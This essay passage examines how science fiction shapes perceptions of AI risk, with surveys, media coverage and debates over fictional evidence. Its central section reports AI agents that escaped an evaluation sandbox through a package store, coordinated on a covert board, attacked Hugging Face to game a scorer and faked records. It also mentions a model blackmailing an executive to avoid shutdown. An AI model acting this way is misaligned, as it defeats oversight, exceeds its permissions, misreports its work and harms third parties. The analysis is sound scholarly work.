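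The nearest thing to a breakdown is a German survey that doesn't measure fiction. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate statements about what AI will do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, so about 230 people rated each one. Several statements resemble steps in a separation story or a revolt. Scores run from −100 to +100, and a negative expectation score means people thought the statement wouldn't come true.

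| Within ten years, AI ... | Expectation | Personal risk | Overall feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| can optimise itself | +45 | +43 | −10 |
| can recreate itself | +21 | +52 | −34 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | +49 | −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | +57 | −46 |
| considers humans a threat | −12 | +39 | −43 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −43 |

On average, these Germans expected AI to improve itself and escape human control, but they didn't expect it to regard people as a threat or destroy them. Their expectations are closer to a separation story than to *The Terminator*. They disliked self-improvement much less than loss of control, so they evidently didn't assume that the first must lead to the second. The survey had no statement about machines acting together or breaking off contact, and different people rated different statements, so it can't show how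 many expect the whole sequence.

An experiment could test how these plots affect readers' fears. One group would read a story in which machines improve themselves and leave, and another would read one in which the same machines stay and attack people. A third would read about capable machines that remain under control, and a fourth would read something unrelated. Researchers would ask everyone how much they feared hostility, loss of control and abandonment, immediately after reading and again some weeks later. They would need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation).

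Recent studies on other subjects show that such a design is practical. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an AI called Corion and varies its autonomy in one experiment and its sentience in another. A researcher could vary hostility and departure in the same way. *The As-If Machine* (2026) randomly assigned 1,007 American adults to a personalised scenario about cuts in science funding, a story about a girl whom doctors had cured of cancer, or an interactive placebo. The placebo matters because taking part in something absorbing can itself change people's answers.

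Even a good experiment would be artificial, because a single story in a laboratory is a poor imitation of a lifetime of films. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, support using experiments to simulate future technologies, but think researchers avoid the method because its results are so open to doubt. People may not know how they would react to a technology that doesn't exist yet. That problem is less serious for a study of fiction, which is meant to explain the fear people feel now.

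### What people fear in 2026

In May, Euronews (2026) reported a King's College London survey in which four in ten respondents said AI has more disadvantages than advantages. Bobby Duffy, a co-author, said that the public, workers, young people and university students were watching AI develop with more fear than excitement, and that their real concern was jobs, especially at entry level.

Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports similar findings from a British study. Half the public thought that job losses caused by AI would do more economic damage than a normal recession, because AI would keep improving and displace workers before they could recover. One in five people, and one in three university students, expected AI to destroy jobs quickly enough to cause civil unrest. People in these surveys seem to worry more about the part of *R.U.R.* in which cheap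 robots take over the work than the part in which the robots kill everyone.

But the surveys concentrate on jobs, so they can't show that people fear unemployment more than loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom in November 2024 about eight uses of AI. This is a sensible way to find out what people think of those uses, but not what they think of machines that nobody is using. People also often struggle to put their views of AI into words, so *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked participants in an online study for their own metaphors for it.

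GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of public opinion research, concludes that opinion is mixed but may lean towards concern, and that awareness and use of AI are rising. As more people use AI every day, films should matter less as a source of basic information, but they could still shape what people imagine when something goes wrong. The King's survey came out before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it doesn't measure the public's reaction to that.

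Brauner and colleagues put the same 71 scenarios about AI to 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought the scenarios more likely on the whole, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. The experts have chosen to work on AI and may gain from it, so self-selection affects them just as it affects science fiction fans. The difference between the groups therefore does not by itself show that films cause the public's extra worry.

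### The argument over the Terminator

When United Nations delegates met in 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, journalists illustrated the story with films. Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor* collects examples, including a *Wall Street Journal* headline about "Judgment Day" with a still from *RoboCop* and a Reuters report with a picture from *The Terminator*. The press referred to Skynet again in 2026, when real AI agents got out of control.

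Critics think these images distort the subject. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, discusses the limitations of the most common stories about AI and suggests how communicators can move beyond them. Cave and colleagues worry that people who picture AI as a robot will think about armed machines instead of biased algorithms. They add that exaggerated fear could keep people from useful systems, such as better medical diagnosis, or lead to bad regulation. Ed Finn, writing in *The New York Times*, called worrying about rogue machines "a dangerous way to think about A.I.".

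Others think the films help. Menadue (2017), in *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, argues that the Terminator can be useful in the real debate over autonomous weapons. This seems plausible, because few people would read an article about a meeting of experts on conventional weapons if it showed a photograph of the meeting instead of the Terminator.

Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, is less sure about the direction of influence. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, he says that the Terminator films keep coming up in the debate, and wonders whether people would fear these weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, doubts that the film industry is mainly responsible. American films and television show many kinds of lethal robot, some of them sympathetic, so she asks why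 everyone uses the image of a robot uprising. She argues that people were already worried about machines that kill, and picked the story that matched that worry.

The evidence gives Carpenter some support. In her study with Young, few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained why they opposed the weapons, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. This isn't decisive, because people don't always know where their fears come from, and they may be embarrassed to tell a pollster that a film influenced them. Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" affected press coverage of the campaign but didn't change support for a ban. The image may therefore do more to attract press coverage than to change readers' opinions.

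That would answer the charge of scaremongering better than the charge of distortion. A picture of a metal skeleton can leave readers as worried as before and still mislead them about what to worry about. An autonomous weapon may kill civilians by mistaking them for soldiers, without rebelling. A newspaper could test this by printing the same report with a picture of a Terminator for some readers and a photograph of the actual weapon for others, then asking both groups what went wrong and who could have prevented it.

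## How the rogue agents of 2026 were compared with fiction

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of how well its models can break into software. By 11 July, some of them had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of these agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release, and they had weaker safeguards than its public products.

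The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a security flaw that the agent must use to obtain a secret code known as a flag. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone and without the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

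Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over this improvised board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

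Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce any flag without doing the task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records to see how they had got the flags, and they hoped private data at Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. They had no grievance against Hugging Face itself. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so most of the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier and scored just as well.

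### Skynet Day

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the break-in, which the announcement's title calls a "security incident during model evaluation". An Associated Press article, published online by the Washington radio station WTOP, introduces "Skynet Day" as "the new shorthand for July 22, 2026", though it quotes nobody else using the phrase. The agents had reached Hugging Face eleven days earlier, so the name marks the day the news spread.

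The article compares the break-in to the alien queen working out how to use a lift in *Aliens*, the velociraptors opening a door in *Jurassic Park*, and the computer HAL reading the astronauts' lips in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In each scene, a creature or machine gets past a barrier that people were relying on. The scenes fit the break-in fairly well, but none involves a machine improving itself or leaving its makers.

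The Associated Press also argues against its own comparison. It says that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", and doubts that James Cameron meant *The Terminator* as a warning, since the idea reportedly came to him in a fever dream. Hürriyet Daily News, a Turkish newspaper, printed a shorter version that left out both remarks. It kept a sentence placing Skynet in "the fictional realm", but that sentence comes near the end.

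Skynet is a single network with a single purpose, and in July the Associated Press could still describe the culprit as one "advanced AI model". A month later, the investigators published their account of more than a thousand agents, which gave journalists a different kind of story to compare with fiction. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* likens the report to a story by Ted Chiang, an American writer known for thoughtful fiction about minds and machines, but calls it wordier and less eloquent. The agents' written reasoning is full of outbursts such as "OH MY GOD!", and The Nation describes the agents as apparently thrilled by their new powers, though it adds that AI agents aren't living beings and can't feel excitement.

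The Nation is less careful when it says that the agents attempted a cover-up. The agents did tamper with their own records, but wherever Wijk and colleagues found a stated reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

An earlier account made the opposite mistake. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right, but the agents' reasoning, published a month later, shows that many knew they were acting outside their task. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead with it.

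Some critics reject the whole comparison. The Nation reports that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, asked to debunk one account of the incident, replied that she hadn't spent decades on research to explain that the Cookie Monster isn't real. Her impatience is understandable if the account gave the agents human feelings, but it doesn't bear on the break-in, which both companies confirmed. At the other extreme, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She has read far more of the evidence than most commentators, but "halfway" is her impression of something nobody has a scale to measure.

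Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, by a scholar of technology law, objects to the word "rogue" because it suggests that the companies could have done little to stop their agents. It offers the film *WarGames* (1983) as a better comparison. In the film, a teenager starts what he takes for a game on a military computer that can launch real missiles. The article argues that software will try anything that might achieve its goal unless somebody sets limits. The point about responsibility is a good one, but OpenAI's agents did have a limit. Their instructions told them to use only the intended flaw, and they discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get round it. The computer in Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* fits the argument better, since nobody had told it not to bombard a ridge.

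### The comparison in autumn

Later in the year, writers made the Skynet comparison in a wider range of stories. NDTV's *The Skynet Question* uses it to introduce military AI and laboratory tests in which models resisted shutdown. It also mentions that the US National Security Agency once had a programme called Skynet, which tracked suspected terrorists through their phone records.

In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, Thorne, a lecturer in computing, accepts that the Skynet story deserves attention but says it depends on "large and unproven steps". He is more worried about people trusting machines that are wrong. He cites a CNN investigation into a US analyst who used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when an official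 caught the error.

The Ukrainian site Comments responded to the AI companies' reports with a list of films, Кравцев's *От симуляции к ядерному ультиматуму*. The list includes *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the film of Jones's novel. The article concludes that machines needn't hate anyone to destroy a civilisation if people give them too much power or word their tasks badly. That conclusion is closer to the July record than "Skynet Day" is.

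Polls from the same weeks show that people had several worries about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but they were much more worried about people using it to harm others. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey in which about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver named Ron Theusch, brought up *The Terminator*, but his main fear was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

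Neither poll measures how much the break-in changed people's minds. The Nation cites a Pew survey in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026, but some of that rise probably came before July.

### Who builds the next model

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote better tools and shared them, but they didn't redesign themselves, because a test doesn't change the underlying model. Evidence about self-improvement has to come from the companies' research departments.

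In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale Anthropic used, which the research group Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI finds a problem, works out a solution, tests it and puts it to use without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

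This is a rapid change, but Claude's share of the work doesn't measure the speed of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about a third faster. To double the pace, AI would have to save half the time. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, which could speed up research further, but the index doesn't measure that. It doesn't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of research.

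Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude does much worse when it has to judge which goals are worth pursuing, and describes this as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. Campbell's machines have a little of the same trouble in "The Last Evolution", where both great advances start with an idea of Roal's.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. It warns that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic compiled its index, also a voluntary release, from its Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company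 also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

The July agents resemble Dneprov's crabs in one way. OpenAI wanted agents that could solve hard problems but got agents that were good at obtaining rewards, much as Cookling got crabs that were good at obtaining metal. OpenAI had trained the research model partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and the training reinforced these habits. However, OpenAI decides whether to build another model from the results, whereas Cookling's crabs keep multiplying without him.

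### Whose computers they were

OpenAI's agents were far from self-sufficient. They ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, used electricity that other people supplied, and lasted only as long as their test runs. They took over servers at Hugging Face and part of a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, where they could run commands. But the model generating those commands still ran on computers that OpenAI controlled.

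Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July. The agents had learned nothing useful about the scorer, and many of their runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. OpenAI's security staff didn't receive the alert that exposed the agents until a week later.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents. It began ending the remaining test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Hugging Face could also shut the agents out. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to.

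Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within a year. Such a swarm would be much harder to switch off than the July agents. It would still need people to run the power stations and make new chips, unless it had also spread to many factories.

### A collective with a manager

Collective action is the part of the record that looks most like fiction. When agents discovered the board, some were as eager to use it as Colossus is to reach Guardian. They divided the work, shared results and agreed on commands such as HOLD and VETO. One agent became a kind of manager and handed out hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received its jobs often passed parts of them on.

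Some agents risked their own tasks to help the others. An experiment might, for example, damage the program an agent needed in order to pass. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs this way, leaving information the rest could use.

The geth make a better comparison than Skynet because, like OpenAI's agents, they are limited programs that achieve more by pooling their efforts. But the geth decide by consensus, which OpenAI's agents often failed to reach. One agent complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. A few read the board, decided that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. Another hesitated for the same reason, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, although it had no good reason to think that the other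 agent could authorise anything.

OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of communicating came from training that let them delegate work to one another. If so, they could have developed it without wanting company or freedom. They sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", but they could have learned those words from technical writing as easily as from novels.

The investigators may also have made the collective look more impressive than it was. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available OpenAI model that also ran about 5 per cent of the attackers. They warn that these assistants made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about and may have exaggerated how well the attack was coordinated.

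### Breaking contact, and Moltbook

Unlike Honest Annie, which lost interest in its makers, OpenAI's agents stayed in contact with people and spent days trying to pass an exam their makers had set. The agents did attempt some concealment, and about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators reviewed contained faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones that they would have missed. Golem XIV kept its secrets much better than the agents, which generally left their written reasoning unaltered, so anyone could read their plans.

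Earlier in the year, many people thought they had seen AI agents break away from humans. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than 150,000 agents within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. They also seemed to be inventing a private language, like the Phites in "Crystal Nights". Elon Musk called the activity "the very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent".

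People were closely involved in the agents' activity on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

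Li then tried to distinguish what the agents posted on their own from what their owners told them to post. A timer typically activated Moltbook's agents every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any time. Li measured how uneven the gaps between an agent's posts were by dividing their standard deviation by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.5. Li classed agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and treated scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

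Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored as autonomous, 54.8 per cent scored as influenced by people, and the rest fell in between. Li also looked for the origins of six viral phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The method is ingenious but rough, because an agent might also post irregularly when its computer keeps crashing. Li's best check uses a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, which fits the idea that those agents had attentive owners. But the wording of the posts, which might also reveal human involvement, was not significantly linked to their timing. Even a perfectly regular agent worked from a personality file that a person could have written,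 so "autonomous" here means only that nobody seems to have been prompting each post.

Other researchers took the posts more literally. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes agents building tools to keep their network running, and suggests that one agent saw maintenance as a "survival instinct" that would let it persist without direct human oversight. An agent might write something similar if its owner had told it to keep a service online.

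Some agents were more sceptical than their readers. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post in which an agent makes fun of the manifestos and claims that agents write them while their humans are off duty. "You're not exercising agency," it writes. "You're filling the gap." In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), another agent describes itself as its user's agent, "not an independent voice". These statements are no better evidence than the manifestos, because a language model can produce either on request. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had issued no public declaration of independence, so anyone watching for manifestos would have missed them.

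### The hole in the sandbox

The containment failure was real. OpenAI ran the agents' commands in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a program can affect. Because the agents needed to install software, OpenAI gave them access to the package store, which had its own limited internet connection. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and used it to reach the outside world. Like the Play Pen in "Crystal Nights", the store was a weakness because the captives couldn't do the work their makers wanted without it. Unlike Vinge's imagined prisoner, the agents didn't have to persuade anyone to let them out.

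The human mistakes would also fit into a novel. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package store. The security team rebuilt the store, which also wiped the board, but the people in charge of the response didn't know the board existed. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents soon had a new board.

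However, OpenAI ran the tests without the software it already used to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the model's tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that the agents escaped from weaker containment than the company could have provided.

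OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses Butler's problem of the man who has reasons to keep the engine running, but only if the alert reaches the person in that position. At Anthropic, where about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

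## How fiction entered AI research

AI researchers were citing fiction long before journalists compared OpenAI's agents with Skynet. Alan Turing listed Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* among the references of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), his paper on whether machines can think, and singled out the chapters that make up "The Book of the Machines". A year later, in a lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers. He added that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel.

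Turing used Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* loosely. In the novel, machines improve because their owners compete, and the Erewhonians ban them before they can take control. Turing had mostly his own reasons for expecting machines to take control, but the novel gave him an illustration that an educated British audience might already know.

Vernor Vinge drew on his own experience as a novelist. He had a doctorate in mathematics and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University while publishing fiction. In his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a chimpanzee linked to a computer becomes much cleverer. Vinge then proposed a story about a human with the same advantage to John W. Campbell, a magazine editor who had written "The Last Evolution". Campbell turned it down and told him that nobody could write it. Vinge came to think that no author can portray a mind far beyond his own.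 At a symposium sponsored by NASA in 1993, he made this difficulty part of his case that people can't foresee what would follow the arrival of superhuman machines. The difficulty limits what novelists can describe, but it doesn't make such machines any more likely.

Other researchers have named the fiction that influenced them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that Isaac Asimov's robot story "Runaround" (1942) set him thinking about how minds might work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has praised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live comfortably among machines far cleverer than they are. Dario Amodei discusses one of these novels, *The Player of Games*, near the end of his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), although he warns earlier in the essay against talking about AI in a "sci-fi" tone.

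People tend to tell stories about the fiction that inspired them after they have succeeded, and these stories leave out anyone whom novels put off the field. *What AI researchers read* is more systematic, drawing on interviews with twenty researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. It finds that literature plays a part in six areas: what they work on, why they chose the career, how they form communities, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics and how they picture the future. Twenty interviews can show that these influences exist, but not how common they are.

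### The argument against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 1990s, grew tired of hearing about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and Asimov's robots whenever he raised the subject. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces his name for the mistake of treating fiction as evidence to a talk he gave in 2003. Yudkowsky set out the full argument in 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

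He begins with how writers choose their plots. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. Such an extinction may be much more likely than an invasion that human heroes defeat, but it would make a dull film.

Correcting for this preference isn't enough, because a novelist also has to pick one outcome, whereas a forecaster can say "I don't know" and spread the probability over several. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a spoof story written like a forecast, in which the hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

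Each detail a writer adds makes the whole story less likely. If a plot has ten independent details and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent. Yet readers tend to feel that added detail makes a story more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension alone.

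Yudkowsky argues that taking a question from fiction starts a discussion in the wrong place. Suppose a question has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers. Finding the right one takes 100 bits of evidence, each of which halves the number that remain. After 98 bits, four candidates are left, so nearly all the evidence goes into narrowing the field. Someone who opens by asking whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that step and is discussing a single candidate chosen by a scriptwriter, even if they answer "no".

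This argument works better against detailed plots than against broad ones. The idea that people may lose control of a machine cleverer than they are is much less specific than the idea of human capsules, and far fewer than 98 bits would justify considering it.

Yudkowsky also thinks that films influence people who don't believe them. He cites research on priming, in which glimpsing a single word affects later judgements, and wonders what a two-hour film might do. Psychologists have since failed to repeat some well-known priming results, which weakens this part of the essay. The evidence has held up much better for anchoring, a related effect in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimates towards it.

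Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone pointed out that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that Tunç didn't exist and that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, perhaps for reasons that had nothing to do with forecasting.

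### What a story can still do

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital money, replied in January 2010 with a post called "Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight". He accepted that fiction provides little evidence of how likely something is, but argued that it can provide insight, meaning something readers could in principle have worked out themselves but hadn't. His example was Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which had made him realize that a superintelligence was possible, that it could turn out badly, and that better network security might be one way to improve the odds.

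A story can also expose an assumption. Dneprov's crabs, which kill a man for the metal in his teeth, are a counterexample to the belief that a machine must hate people before it can harm them. One coherent example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, but a skilled writer can hide an impossible step, as Campbell does with a mind made of pure energy. Restating the point without the characters helps guard against this. Unlike "Tunç was crippled", Vinge's argument about the fast-thinking prisoner still works as an argument when restated this way, because anyone can check the arithmetic and dispute the assumptions.

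Yudkowsky has continued to argue through fiction. In one of his later dialogues, two robots with names adapted from Lem's *The Cyberiad* argue about whether the humans they have discovered could ever be dangerous. A reader objected that the plot makes one side look more thoroughly refuted than it is, and accused Yudkowsky of the fallacy he himself had named. Invented debates are especially open to this complaint because the author also writes the losing side's arguments.

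### Pulp plots and the opposite mistake

A film isn't evidence for or against a danger. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) complains that critics of AI risk often attack the plots of films and sometimes attribute those plots to researchers who have explicitly rejected them. He separates "pulp" singularities, such as Skynet's robots hunting down survivors, from scientific hypotheses. He says the careful hypotheses share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity beyond which human affairs can't go on as before.

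Eden also distinguishes the malevolent machines of pulp fiction from the indifferent ones that concern writers of the serious literature. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without wanting it to go extinct, and people who build a motorway don't hate the ants in its path.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate fiction from research. Eden himself says that some science fiction has contributed greatly to understanding AI's risks, and Lem's Honest Annie is as indifferent as any machine in a philosophy paper. Appearing in an academic paper doesn't make a claim scientific either, and a hypothesis about acceleration still needs a measurement that could contradict it.

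The report is also too confident that people can ignore the possibility of machines with human traits. Eden argues that such traits wouldn't appear spontaneously. That was reasonable in 2016, but language models learn from human writing and could pick up human traits from it.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports a common objection from sceptics that there is no clear path from current tools to "sci-fi-like horrors". If there really is no path, that is a good reason to doubt the danger, and researchers can look for one. Calling the horrors "sci-fi-like" adds nothing to the argument, because dangers described in fiction can become real. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and the United States used atomic bombs in war in 1945.

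The label does matter if someone fears AI only because of a film. Pointing this out removes their reason, so they should be less confident. But it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, because other people may have better reasons for it.

### Two forecasts told as stories

*AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, describes the near future month by month. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander. An invented company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents that take over more and more of the company's research. Agent-4 deceives its makers and sets out to design Agent-5 to serve its own aims. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and the AIs eventually kill humanity. In the other, it slows down and keeps control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

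AI 2027 describes its task as impossible and compares it to a military exercise about a war over Taiwan. It argues that writing out the whole sequence helps its writers notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. They backed the story with separate papers on timing, security and other subjects, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Wei Dai could accept this defence, since it treats the story as a way to find ideas. But the writers also called the scenario their best guess, which has to meet a higher standard than an exercise does.

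Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. A physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model behind the dates more specifically. In one version, each doubling in the length of the tasks that AI can do takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. By the formula for shrinking intervals between redesigns, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes five months, the curve reaches infinity in just over four years, even from a fairly modest starting point. Titotal found little justification for that shape. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model.

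The title also illustrates anchoring. When they published, several authors thought superhuman AI would probably arrive somewhat later than in the story. The supporting papers could give a range of dates, but the title names a single year. Similarly, the story's two endings are better than one but still far from a probability distribution.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic sets to work on hard mathematics. Sable uses the time to plan its escape, gets copies of itself running elsewhere and later releases a virus that causes cancers.

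Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the story of Sable as a prediction. They say the path is hard to predict but the ending is easy, much as an amateur playing a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but can be sure of losing. So they can admit that every detail about Sable is probably wrong without giving up their conclusion. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, as long as the story doesn't make readers think the conclusion is more likely.

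The comparison with chess explains their claim better than it supports it. People are confident about the chess program because it has beaten human players in a huge number of games, but no superintelligence has such a record, so the prediction has to rest on the book's other chapters. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it assumes a sudden jump in AI's abilities without properly defending that assumption. Scott Alexander, who agrees with much of the book, thought the story sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. *AI 2027*, which he helped to write, reaches a similar ending without such a jump.

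The story gives readers something specific to dispute. They might object, for instance, that a real company would monitor an AI during a long unsupervised run. The July break-in is better evidence on this than any novel, and it counts against the objection, because OpenAI ran those tests without the monitoring software it already had.

### Do the stories train the machines?

A novel can now influence AI without any researcher reading it, because language models learn from text that includes fiction, reviews of fiction and arguments about it. In March 2025, the AI researcher Alex Turner suggested that writing about dangerous AI might make models dangerous, and called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". An AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers intend.

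Anthropic has blamed such writing for Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail in a test the company described in 2025. The model managed the email of an invented firm and learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In some versions of the test, it tried to blackmail him up to 96 per cent of the time. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes the company's statement in May 2026 that the original source of the behaviour was internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), describes this text as "stories".

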